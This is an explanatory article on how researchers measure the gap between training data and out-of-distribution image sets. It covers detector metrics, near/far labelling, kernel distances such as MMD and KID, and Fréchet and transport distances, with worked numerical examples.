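# Distance measures between training data and shifted data in out-of-distribution detection

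## What out-of-distribution detection is and why the gap is measured

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples of each class, then assigns every new picture a class from the list, even if the picture shows nothing on the list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of catching such pictures. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. An ordinary classifier labels a selfie as some dish, when a good system would reject it. This mistake stems from the closed-world assumption that the data a system receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Data from that distribution and its classes are in-distribution (ID). An OOD set is a test set whose images belong to none of the training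 classes.

Some OOD sets are much harder to detect than others. Intuitively, a dog-breed classifier will fail to detect wolves more often than handwritten digits, because wolves are closer to its training data. Researchers have used this intuition to label OOD sets "near" or "far", and more recently have measured how far each set lies from the training data. These distances are useful mainly if they predict how hard a set is to detect, which is much less certain than intuition suggests.

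### Detectors and how researchers grade them

A classifier usually assigns high confidence to one of its classes even when a picture fits none of them. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. With three classes and logits of 2, 0 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 79%. If the 2 becomes a 4, the probability rises to 96%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the misplaced confidence to this fast growth of the exponential. When they fed random noise to a classifier trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

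A detector gives each single input a score and compares the score with a threshold to call the input ID or OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest one, which uses the highest softmax probability as the score and calls the input OOD when it is low. This can work despite the high probability for noise, because a detector needs only a difference between the scores of the two groups. If noise gets 91% and real digits usually get more, a threshold between them still works.

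Two numbers measure a detector's performance. Suppose a food classifier receives pictures of three dishes it was trained to recognize and two pictures it should reject, and the detector scores each picture by the classifier's highest softmax probability.

| Image | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | ID | 0.98 |
| Sushi | ID | 0.90 |
| Soup | ID | 0.60 |
| Selfie | OOD | 0.75 |
| Street sign | OOD | 0.40 |

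AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. Three ID images and two OOD images make six pairs, and a pair is correct if the ID image scores higher. The pizza and the sushi score higher than both OOD images, which gives four correct pairs. The soup scores higher than the street sign but not the selfie, which gives a fifth, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. This equals the area under the curve that plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%.

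FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Accepting two of the three dishes falls short of 95%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60 to include the soup. At that threshold, the detector also accepts the selfie but rejects the street sign, so FPR95 is one OOD image out of two, or 50%.

FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first release of a widely used benchmark, treats ID images as positive, which gives FPR95 the meaning above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD images as positive, so FPR95 becomes the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it flags 95% of the OOD images. In the five-picture example, flagging the selfie means also flagging the soup, one of the three dishes, so FPR95 is 33% instead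 of 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC stays the same if the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed, because every pair stays in the same order.

The digit classifier labeled the noise with 91% confidence, but the simple detector still separated it fairly well, with an AUROC of 90%. Another experiment in the same paper is more relevant to distance. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on *Wall Street Journal* text and then tried to detect text from other sources. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, which they attributed to weblogs being closer in style to newswire. However, they didn't measure closeness, and two collections of text are too few to establish a rule.

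### A change of content and a change of appearance

The weblogs differed from the newspaper in style, while a selfie differs from a plate of food in what it shows. Researchers distinguish these two kinds of shift. Semantic shift is a change in what the images show, such as new classes, and covariate shift is a change in their style, quality or lighting. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system, for which a bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no bicycle class, and familiar objects at night are a covariate shift.

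OOD detection is about semantic shift. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) states the usual rule that an input is ID if its class is one of the training classes, however odd it looks, because the classifier should be able to handle it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry dog, which is still a dog, so a detector that flags it has made an error.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* presents the two shifts as orthogonal axes, which is helpful for designing experiments, but real datasets don't separate them so cleanly. Write P(Y) for the distribution of classes and P(X) for the distribution of images. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that a shift in P(Y) also shifts P(X), since new classes come with new-looking images. P(X), however, can shift while P(Y) stays the same. A distance computed from the images alone therefore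 responds to both kinds of shift, and a large value could come from either. Photographs of known classes in heavy fog could be farther from the training data than clear photographs of new classes, though an OOD detector is only meant to catch the new classes.

### Embeddings, and how CLIP ties images to text

Researchers rarely measure these distances on raw pixels, because moving a cat a little to the left changes most of the pixel values even though the picture still shows the same cat. Instead, they use an encoder, a network that turns an image or a text into a vector called an embedding. Every ordinary classifier contains an encoder. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) write a classifier as two steps: an encoder maps the image to the vector in the next-to-last layer, and a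 linear head maps that vector to the logits. The class centroid is the average embedding of the training images in one class. Researchers often compare two embeddings using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Training an encoder on ten classes does not require it to distinguish things that don't matter for those classes. To measure distances between datasets, researchers therefore often use encoders with much broader training, above all CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs lie in one shared space. Training takes a batch of N pairs and computes the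 cosine similarity of every image with every text, giving N × N values, of which N belong to true pairs. A cross-entropy loss measures how well the model matches each image to its own text among the N, and each text to its own image. Lowering the loss pushes the similarity of true pairs up and that of the N² − N false pairs down. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so every image was compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones, and training ran through the data 32 times. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the words that went with an image. They deliberately simplified the task to matching, which made learning about four times as efficient on their test.

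A class can therefore have a position in this space before anyone has collected a picture of it. Averaging the text encoder's outputs for "a photo of a dog" and a few similar prompts gives a text prototype for the class. Some detectors use an image's closeness to this prototype to estimate how well the image fits the class name.

### A score for one input, a distance for a whole set

The word "distance" occurs on both sides of this subject, and the two uses are easy to mix up.

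A deployed detector receives one image and has no OOD data to compare it with. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a detector as a score function with a threshold that accepts most ID data. The task is difficult because OOD data are absent from training. Many detectors do compute a distance. In *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a family of detectors that measure how far an input lies from the nearest ID centroid or prototype. This distance is still a score for a single input, used to decide whether that input is OOD.

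A dataset distance is one number for the gap between an entire OOD set and the ID data. Computing it requires having the OOD set and knowing that it is OOD. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compute four such distances on CLIP embeddings. Two are global distances, which compare the sets as wholes and ignore class labels. The other two are class-aware and start from how close images are to the ID classes, using centroids or text prototypes. None of the four uses a detector's output. They describe a benchmark and can't be used to determine whether a single input, such as a selfie given to a food classifier, is OOD.

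A detector's score and a dataset distance can use the same arithmetic, which blurs the line between them. For example, a detector can score each OOD image by its distance to the nearest class centroid, and averaging those scores over the set gives a dataset distance. This is legitimate, but it matters when someone reports that the distance predicts detection difficulty, meaning how poorly a stated detector on a stated classifier separates the set from ID data. If the distance and the detector share an encoder and a formula, some of the agreement is there by construction.

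### Near and far by judgement

Before anyone computed such distances on a large scale, benchmark builders sorted OOD sets by eye. In the 2022 release of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD sets as those with only a semantic shift from the ID data, and far-OOD sets as those that also had an obvious covariate shift. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the near sets were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects. The far sets included handwritten digits, surface textures and scenes. Yang and colleagues also removed 1,207 images from Tiny ImageNet because they belonged to CIFAR-10 classes.

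For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues kept to this kind of reasoning in version 1.5. For ImageNet-1K, they judged that the thousand classes were too varied for label meanings to determine which datasets were near, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. As a result, several datasets moved between the near and far groups. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues describes the groups as based on semantic similarity and puts those datasets back in their original groups.

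| OOD set for ImageNet-1K | Yang and colleagues, 2022 | Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | near (by implication) | far | near |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | near (by implication) | far | near |
| Textures | far | far | far |
| NINCO (hand-checked images) | not included | near | near |
| SSB-hard (980 other ImageNet categories) | not included | near | near |

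*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the 2023 convention, defining near and far on ImageNet by detection difficulty. This does little harm when comparing detectors, but it is circular when studying distance, because if "far" means that detectors did well, they do well on far sets by definition. Zhang and colleagues cite the wide AUROC margin between their two ImageNet groups as a sign that the groups differ in difficulty, but sorting by difficulty would produce that margin anyway.

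Their CIFAR-100 results are a fairer test because the near and far groups are based on content. With the highest softmax probability as the score, the far images were harder to detect, with an average AUROC of 77.76% against 80.27% for the near sets. These figures average three training runs with a spread of less than half a point, so the result was not an accident of one run. The order reversed with ViM, a detector that also uses the part of an embedding outside the main directions of the ID data. It gave 74.98% on the near sets and 81.70% on the far ones, from classifiers trained in the same way. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a wider gap in the expected direction for a CLIP-based method, with 84.19% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 99.97% for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

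The formal definition of OOD does not help rank the sets either. Zhang and colleagues call a distribution OOD when nearly all of its probability falls where the ID distribution has practically none, such as images of cars shown to a classifier of animals. Under that definition the two distributions do not overlap, so a measure based only on overlap would give every OOD set the same maximal gap, whether it contained wolves or digits. Ranking the sets requires a space in which distributions that do not overlap can still be closer together or farther apart.

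A few researchers have tried to replace the labels with numbers. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses an earlier measure, the confusion log probability, which is the logarithm of the average probability that an ensemble of classifiers assigns to an ID class over the OOD images. The paper calls a pair of datasets far if the absolute value of this measure is above 6.5, near if it is below, and both if the pair has values on either side. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for detecting objects within images, uses the similarity of CLIP embeddings to argue for an additional category, "farther". Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use a clustering algorithm to form near, mid and far groups from their four distances. In their grouping, SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, is mid for classifiers trained on CIFAR and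 far for one trained on Tiny ImageNet, a difference that a fixed label could not express.

People disagree about what the gap is, so these attempts do not all measure the same thing. Some see it as a difference between two distributions, regardless of class labels. Others see it as the distance from the OOD images to the nearest known class, which is the one a classifier is most likely to confuse them with. Work with image-text models suggests that it is a difference in meaning, which can be measured using the names of the classes. The most sceptical view is that the gap exists only relative to a particular classifier and detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues lend support to this view by calling the difficulty of an OOD set model-dependent.

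## Kernel distances between whole datasets

Measuring the gap as a difference between two distributions takes only two sets of images and an encoder. Nobody has to label the images or say in advance what changed, so one number can cover new classes, a new camera and changes nobody anticipated. The measurement also doesn't require the embeddings to follow a Gaussian distribution, and often they don't. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) reports that embeddings from Inception, an image classifier often used as an encoder, are never negative and that about 2% of their components are exactly zero. A Gaussian would produce negative values and almost never an exact zero.

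Kernel distances can also compare distributions that do not overlap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure based on the ratio of two probabilities, is infinite for such a pair, and the related Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same value for every such pair. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can still rank these pairs because it compares averages over the two sets. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), a survey, traces MMD to a 2006 paper by Arthur Gretton and colleagues. Their 2012 paper, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, is the usual reference for MMD's estimators and the statistical test based on it.

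### From averages to kernels

The simplest way to compare two sets of embeddings is to average each set and measure the distance between the averages. This misses any difference that doesn't change the average. For example, {−1, 1} and {−3, 3} both average 0, though the second set is three times as wide. Adding the square of each number as a second feature captures this difference in width. Each x becomes the pair (x, x²), and the averages become (0, 1) and (0, 9).

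A kernel lets us add features like these without listing them. It is a function k(x, y) that equals the inner product of the feature vectors of x and y, and it works as a similarity score. For single numbers, the kernel (xy + 1)² expands to x²y² + 2xy + 1, which is the inner product of (x², √2·x, 1) and (y², √2·y, 1). The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), corresponds to infinitely many features. It equals 1 when two points are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ.

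MMD is the distance between the average feature vectors of the two distributions. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) likewise explains the squared MMD as a squared Euclidean distance in the kernel's feature space.

Identical distributions always have an MMD of zero, but different distributions can too unless the kernel is characteristic, which means that different distributions always have different average feature vectors. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but polynomial kernels are not. A cubic kernel on single numbers, (xy + 1)³, has only the features 1, x, x² and x³, up to constants, so its MMD is zero whenever two distributions have the same averages of x, x² and x³. For example, one variable might be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another might be 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both have averages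 of 0, 1 and 0 for x, x² and x³, so their cubic MMD is zero, although they have no value in common.

If an encoder gives two kinds of image the same embedding, even a characteristic kernel applied to the embeddings cannot separate them. As Bińkowski and colleagues note, computing MMD on embeddings is the same as computing it on the images with a kernel that includes the encoder, so choosing an encoder is part of choosing the kernel.

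### Estimating MMD from samples

Write P for the ID distribution and Q for the OOD distribution. Expanding the square of the distance between the two average feature vectors gives three inner products, and each of them is an average similarity:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

Here E is an average, X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within the ID data to the average similarity within the OOD data and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two datasets.

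Estimating this from n ID points and m OOD points means replacing each average with an average over pairs in the sample:

- the sum of k over all ordered pairs of different ID points, divided by n(n − 1)
- plus the sum over all ordered pairs of different OOD points, divided by m(m − 1)
- minus twice the sum over all ID–OOD pairs, divided by nm.

The first two sums leave out pairs of a point with itself, because such a pair is not two independent draws. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) adds that it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate.

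In a small example, the ID points are 0 and 1, the OOD points are 2 and 3, and the kernel is Gaussian with a width of 1. Points 1 apart have a similarity of 0.607, points 2 apart have 0.135, and points 3 apart have 0.011.

| Pairs | Similarities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Within ID (0, 1) | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| Within OOD (2, 3) | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| Between (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 2), (1, 3) | 0.135, 0.011, 0.607, 0.135 | 0.222 |

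The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77. Including each point's similarity of 1 with itself would raise the two within-set averages to 0.803 and the result to 1.16.

If the sets are interleaved instead, with 0 and 2 as ID and 1 and 3 as OOD, the unbiased estimate is −0.64. A squared distance can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate of it must sometimes be negative to average zero when the distributions are the same. The version with self-pairs gives 0.22 for these sets and can never be negative.

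*A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) lists both versions among the three estimators in Gretton's 2012 paper, and they are easy to confuse. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), a genetics paper, describes its estimator as unbiased but gives the formula that includes self-pairs. The difference matters when ranking OOD sets by distance. With a Gaussian kernel, the self-pairs add an amount that shrinks as the sample grows, so a small OOD set would look farther away than a large one from the same distribution.

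### The width of the kernel

The result of 0.77 depends heavily on the width. With a width of 0.1, each point is similar only to itself, so all the averages are practically zero, and so is the MMD. With a width of 100, all four points look almost identical, and the squared MMD is 0.0004. With such a wide Gaussian kernel, the MMD measures little more than the difference between the two means and loses the sensitivity to shape that was the reason for using a kernel.

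The width is commonly set from the data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a study of how to detect changes in incoming data, uses the median distance between the points of the two sets combined. This is reasonable for a single comparison but awkward for ranking OOD sets, because the width changes with each set. In the four-point example the median distance is 1.5, which gives a squared MMD of 0.72. Moving the OOD points from 2 and 3 to 12 and 13 raises the median to 11.5, and the squared MMD rises only to 0.83, whereas it would have risen to 1.60 if the width had stayed at 1.5. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) states that squared MMD values are not comparable across kernels. Changing the width of a Gaussian kernel gives a different kernel, so ranking OOD sets requires one fixed width for all of them.

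Bińkowski and colleagues avoid relying on a single width by adding up Gaussian kernels with six widths from 2 to 80. They prefer the rational quadratic kernel, a continuous mixture of Gaussian kernels that is also characteristic, because it falls off more slowly with distance. The exponential decay of a Gaussian kernel caused them serious problems in high dimensions.

### Where the two sets differ

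MMD can also be defined as the maximum difference between a function's mean over P and its mean over Q, among all functions up to a certain size in the kernel's feature space. This definition gives MMD its name. The function that reaches the maximum is called the witness function. Up to a scaling factor, its value at a point is the point's average similarity to the ID data minus its average similarity to the OOD data.

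In the four-point example, this difference is 0.73 at 0, falls to zero at 1.5, halfway between the sets, and reaches −0.73 at 3. Averaging it over the ID points and subtracting its average over the OOD points gives 1.16, the squared MMD with self-pairs. The witness function thus breaks the distance down into contributions from individual images, and sorting the OOD images by their witness values shows which ones contribute most to it.

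Computing the witness function requires the OOD set, so it is not a ready-made detector. It also fails on points far from both sets. At 20, which is far from all four data points, every similarity is practically zero, and so is the witness function. The function has the same value at 1.5, but there it is because the point is equally similar to both sets.

### Kernels that a network learns

When a kernel includes an encoder, a researcher can train the encoder specifically to compare datasets. *KernelNet* (2019) describes the usual construction, in which a network turns each image into features and a Gaussian kernel compares them. *Implicit Kernel Learning* (2019) gives the aim as choosing the kernel with the largest MMD, because a larger distance between different distributions is a stronger signal. Both papers use this method to train image generators, but it suits a test for differences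 just as well, because training can find features that separate the two sets better than raw pixels do.

Training the network also introduces bias, because a network trained to maximize the difference between two samples will find some difference even if both come from the same distribution. Bińkowski and colleagues show that the MMD estimate is unbiased for a fixed network, but choosing the network from samples makes it a biased estimate of the largest MMD that any network could reach. Training the network on one half of the data and computing the MMD on the other keeps chance differences in the first half from inflating the estimate.

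Learned kernels are unsuitable for ranking OOD sets, even when the data is split, because each OOD set would get its own network and therefore its own scale. A network trained to maximize the difference could also produce a huge distance from something trivial, such as how the collectors of a dataset resized their images. Learned kernels are best for testing whether two sets differ at all. Ranking requires a fixed kernel, even if it is less sensitive.

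### The kernel inception distance

The best-known fixed choice is the kernel inception distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues proposed for judging generated images. KID is the squared MMD between two sets of Inception embeddings with the kernel

k(u, v) = (u·v/d + 1)³

where u·v is the inner product of two embeddings and d is the number of components in each, 2,048 for Inception. This kernel has no width to tune. It is not characteristic, but the cube makes KID reflect differences in the variance and skewness of the embeddings as well as in their means. The work grows with the square of the sample size, so Bińkowski and colleagues recommend averaging several estimates from small samples. For most of their scores they drew 1,000 images at a time and repeated this 100 times. When they compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, the estimates settled at zero even for small samples,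 as they should for two sets from practically the same source.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use KID as one of their two global distances, averaging over 50 random subsets of up to 1,000 embeddings from each set. They keep the cubic kernel but replace Inception with CLIP and scale every embedding to length 1. This scaling has a large effect on what KID measures, as can be seen from a short calculation with the kernel's formula.

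The inner product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so it lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by d makes it tiny. With d = 512, the quantity t = u·v/d is never larger than 0.002 in size. Multiplying out the cube gives

(1 + t)³ = 1 + 3t + 3t² + t³

and for such small t, the term 3t² is at most 0.2% of 3t, while t³ is smaller still. The kernel is therefore almost a straight line in u·v.

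The next step is to put these terms into the formula for squared MMD, which adds the two within-set averages and subtracts twice the average between the sets. The constant 1 cancels, since 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The term 3t contributes 3/d times the same combination of plain inner products, and that combination is the squared distance between the two average embeddings. So

KID ≈ (3/d) × ‖average ID embedding − average OOD embedding‖²

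The squared term can add at most 6/d², or about 0.00002 for d = 512, and the cubed term is negligible.

The largest KID that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report for CIFAR-10 is 0.0021, for the scene photographs of Places365. With d = 512, this corresponds to a squared distance of 0.0021 × 512/3, or about 0.36, between the means, and so a distance of about 0.60. Differences other than the one between the means account for at most about 1% of this KID. For CIFAR-100, which has a KID of 0.0002, they account for at most about 11%.

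The conversion depends on how many components the encoder's embeddings have. Of the three versions of CLIP that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 produce embeddings with 512 components, and the largest, ViT-L/14, produces embeddings with 768. If the 0.0021 came from ViT-L/14, the squared distance would be about 0.54. The near-linearity holds in either case and is stronger with a larger d.

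The tiny values are therefore not evidence that the sets are close. For generated bedroom images, Bińkowski and colleagues report KIDs from 0.028 to 0.370 on Inception embeddings, which they don't scale to unit length. Most of the difference in magnitude could come from dividing by d.

A more serious consequence is that KID on unit-length CLIP embeddings does little more than compare averages. In an artificial example, half the ID embeddings point 60° to the left of some direction and half point 60° to the right, so their average points straight ahead with a length of 0.5. Three quarters of the OOD embeddings point straight ahead and one quarter point straight back, which gives the same average. KID is therefore almost zero, even though every OOD embedding is at least 60° from every ID embedding. The distance between means may still rank OOD sets well on real CLIP embeddings, but the kernel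 would contribute little to that result.

Multiplying the embeddings by √d before applying the kernel would fix this, because t would then equal the cosine and the squared and cubed terms would be large enough to affect the distance. A Gaussian kernel would also work if its width were suitable. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so with a width of 10 the distance would again depend almost entirely on the means. The width matters for the same reason in CMMD, a measure for generated images that uses a Gaussian kernel on CLIP embeddings.

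### Testing whether two sets differ

An MMD estimate is rarely exactly zero, even for two samples from the same distribution, so a researcher needs to know how large a value chance alone would produce. This is difficult to work out from theory because the usual statistic has an intractable limiting distribution when the two distributions are equal (Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas, 2022, *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*).

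The usual solution is a permutation test. If P and Q are the same, the labels "ID" and "OOD" are arbitrary, so shuffling them shouldn't systematically change the MMD. The researcher pools the points, shuffles the labels many times and computes the MMD for each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original, usually after adding 1 to both the count and the total so that it can't be zero. The researcher rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal if the p-value is below a chosen level, typically 5%. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* gives an example with 70 points from each distribution and 2,000 shuffles.

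The four-point example is small enough to check every case. There are three ways to split the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 into two pairs:

| Split | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.77 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.12 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.64 |

The original split has the largest value of the three possible splits, so the p-value is 1/3. Although the two sets are completely separate and the estimated distance is large, four points are too few to show that the difference isn't due to chance.

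The permutation test is slow on large datasets because each shuffle takes time proportional to the square of the sample size. Shekhar and colleagues avoid shuffling by splitting the sample and dividing the statistic by an estimate of its spread. On large samples, their test is much faster and only slightly less likely to detect a real difference.

*Failing Loudly* put such tests through a broad trial on images. Rabanser and colleagues took MNIST and CIFAR-10 and altered the test images in various ways, including noise, rotation, adversarial changes and the removal of images from one class. They varied the strength of the change and altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. For each case they reduced the images to a smaller representation, drew between 10 and 10,000 test images, and ran a test at the 5% level, averaging over five random splits of the data. They stopped at 1,000 images for MMD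 because of its cost. These are some of their detection rates for MMD:

| Changes and representation | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes, raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% |
| All changes, untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% |
| Small changes, untrained autoencoder | 11% | 14% | 33% |
| Large changes, untrained autoencoder | 34% | 68% | 93% |

An autoencoder is a network designed to compress and reconstruct images. Even with random weights, the one used here gave MMD a better representation than raw pixels did.

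The best method overall used no kernel and ran a separate one-dimensional test on each class probability from an ordinary classifier's softmax output, with a strict correction for multiple tests. It detected 70% of the changes with 1,000 images and 79% with 10,000, while MMD on the same probabilities detected only 50% with 1,000. The researchers were surprised that separate tests generally performed about as well as MMD. This is evidence against MMD gaining a large practical advantage from comparing all dimensions at once.

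Those experiments date from 2018 and used small images and networks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how MMD performs on CLIP embeddings. They also differed from OOD benchmarks because the altered images still belonged to the original classes. MMD needs no labels, so it can detect changes that leave an image's class the same. In one case, Rabanser and colleagues kept images of only one class and rotated, moved or zoomed some of them. With 100 images, MMD detected the change every time, though an ideal OOD detector would have accepted every image.

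### Significance, distance and detection

A small p-value does not necessarily mean a large distance. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that the threshold for rejecting equality typically depends on the sample sizes. As the samples grow, chance produces smaller MMD values and the threshold falls, so with a characteristic kernel and enough data, even a small real difference becomes significant. Because the images in an OOD set come from other classes, the test is almost certain to reject equality, and the p-value mostly reflects how many images the researcher used.

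Rabanser and colleagues found two statistically significant differences that did no harm. The first was between the official training and test images of MNIST, which are supposed to be a random split. The handwritten sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centered. The difference is hard to see by eye, but a one-dimensional test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The second was in COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects on a turntable. They used images from one half of the rotation as the original data and images from the other half as the new data. The tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

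Statistical significance is even less informative about single inputs. Suppose a score follows bell curves with the same spread for ID and OOD images, and the OOD average is higher by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 10,000 images in each set, the difference between the averages is about seven times its standard error, and the p-value is around 10⁻¹². A detector that uses this score has an AUROC of 53%, barely better than guessing. Averaging over thousands of images removes the noise that makes each one hard to judge, but a detector has only one image. Rabanser and colleagues state that comparing whole distributions does not let them decide whether a given sample is OOD.

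A large distance is better evidence than a small p-value, but both describe the set as a whole. Suppose half of an OOD set has embeddings that look exactly like ID data, while the other half is far from it, at an MMD of 0.8. The set's average feature vector lies halfway between the averages of the two halves, so its MMD from the ID data is 0.4. Even a detector that catches every distant image can do no better than chance on the rest, so its AUROC is at most 75% and its FPR95 is about 48%. Another OOD set could also have an MMD of 0.4 because all its images lie in a tight cluster just outside the ID data, and a good detector could catch them all.

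## Fréchet and optimal transport distances in feature space

The Fréchet distance (FD) is the other global distance that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compute on CLIP embeddings. It comes from optimal transport, which measures how far the ID embeddings would have to move to become the OOD embeddings. The full transport distance is hard to compute in high dimensions, so FD uses the transport distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to each set.

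### Moving one set onto another

A transport plan pairs the points of two sets. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared distance between paired points that any plan can achieve. In the MMD example, the ID points are 0 and 1 and the OOD points are 2 and 3. Pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives a squared distance of 4 for each pair, so the average is 4. Pairing 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 gives 9 and 1, for an average of 5. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is therefore 4, and the distance itself is 2. If the sets differ in size, a plan can split a point and pair its parts with different points.

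For two equal-sized sets of single numbers, pairing the points in sorted order always gives an optimal transport plan, so computing the distance takes little more than sorting. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *MIND* to build a distance that is faster to compute.

If the OOD points move from 2 and 3 to 12 and 13, the Wasserstein distance grows from 2 to 12. MMD with a Gaussian kernel stops growing once the similarities between the sets are practically zero, so it is poor at ranking two sets that are both far from the training data. This advantage of transport shrinks on embeddings scaled to length 1, where no two points are more than 2 apart.

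### The Fréchet formula

For two Gaussians, the squared Wasserstein distance has an exact formula:

FD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½)

Here μ_P and μ_Q are the average ID and OOD embeddings, and Σ_P and Σ_Q are their covariance matrices, which record how much the embeddings vary in each direction. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Despite its name, FD is a squared distance. When computed on Inception embeddings, it is called the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the most common score for image generators.

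The first term measures how far the center has moved. The second measures the change in spread. In one dimension, the covariance matrix is just the variance s², and the second term becomes s_P² + s_Q² − 2s_P s_Q. With m for the mean, the formula reduces to

FD = (m_P − m_Q)² + (s_P − s_Q)²

If the ID data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD set has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, FD is 9 + 1 = 10.

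In more than one dimension, the covariance term also depends on the orientation of the spread. Suppose the ID and OOD embeddings have the same mean, but the ID embeddings have a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the OOD embeddings have the reverse. The total variance is equal, but the covariance term is (3 − 1)² + (1 − 3)² = 8.

This term distinguishes FD from KID on unit-length CLIP embeddings, where KID is nearly equal to 3/d times the squared distance between the means. That squared distance is also FD's first term, so the two global distances agree to some extent by construction. FD can still detect differences that KID misses. In the earlier example with ID embeddings 60° to the left and right, KID was almost zero because the means coincided, but FD is 1.5, out of a maximum of 4 for unit-length vectors.

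In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) found a similar difference on real Inception embeddings. They rotated a sample slightly around its mean, which changes its orientation but not its total variance, and ran permutation tests against an unrotated sample. FD detected the rotation in 16 of 20 runs with 390 images per sample, while KID's kernel detected it in 3 of 20, even with 780 images per sample. They did not run this test on CLIP embeddings.

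### The Gaussian blind spot

FD uses only the mean and covariance, so it cannot detect any other difference between two distributions. For example, an equal mixture of the Gaussians N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1), written as N(mean, variance), has mean 0 and variance 26. The variance within each component contributes 1, and the squared distance from each component's mean to the overall mean contributes 25. The FD between this mixture and the single Gaussian N(0, 26) is therefore exactly zero, although the mixture has two separate peaks and the Gaussian has one wide peak.

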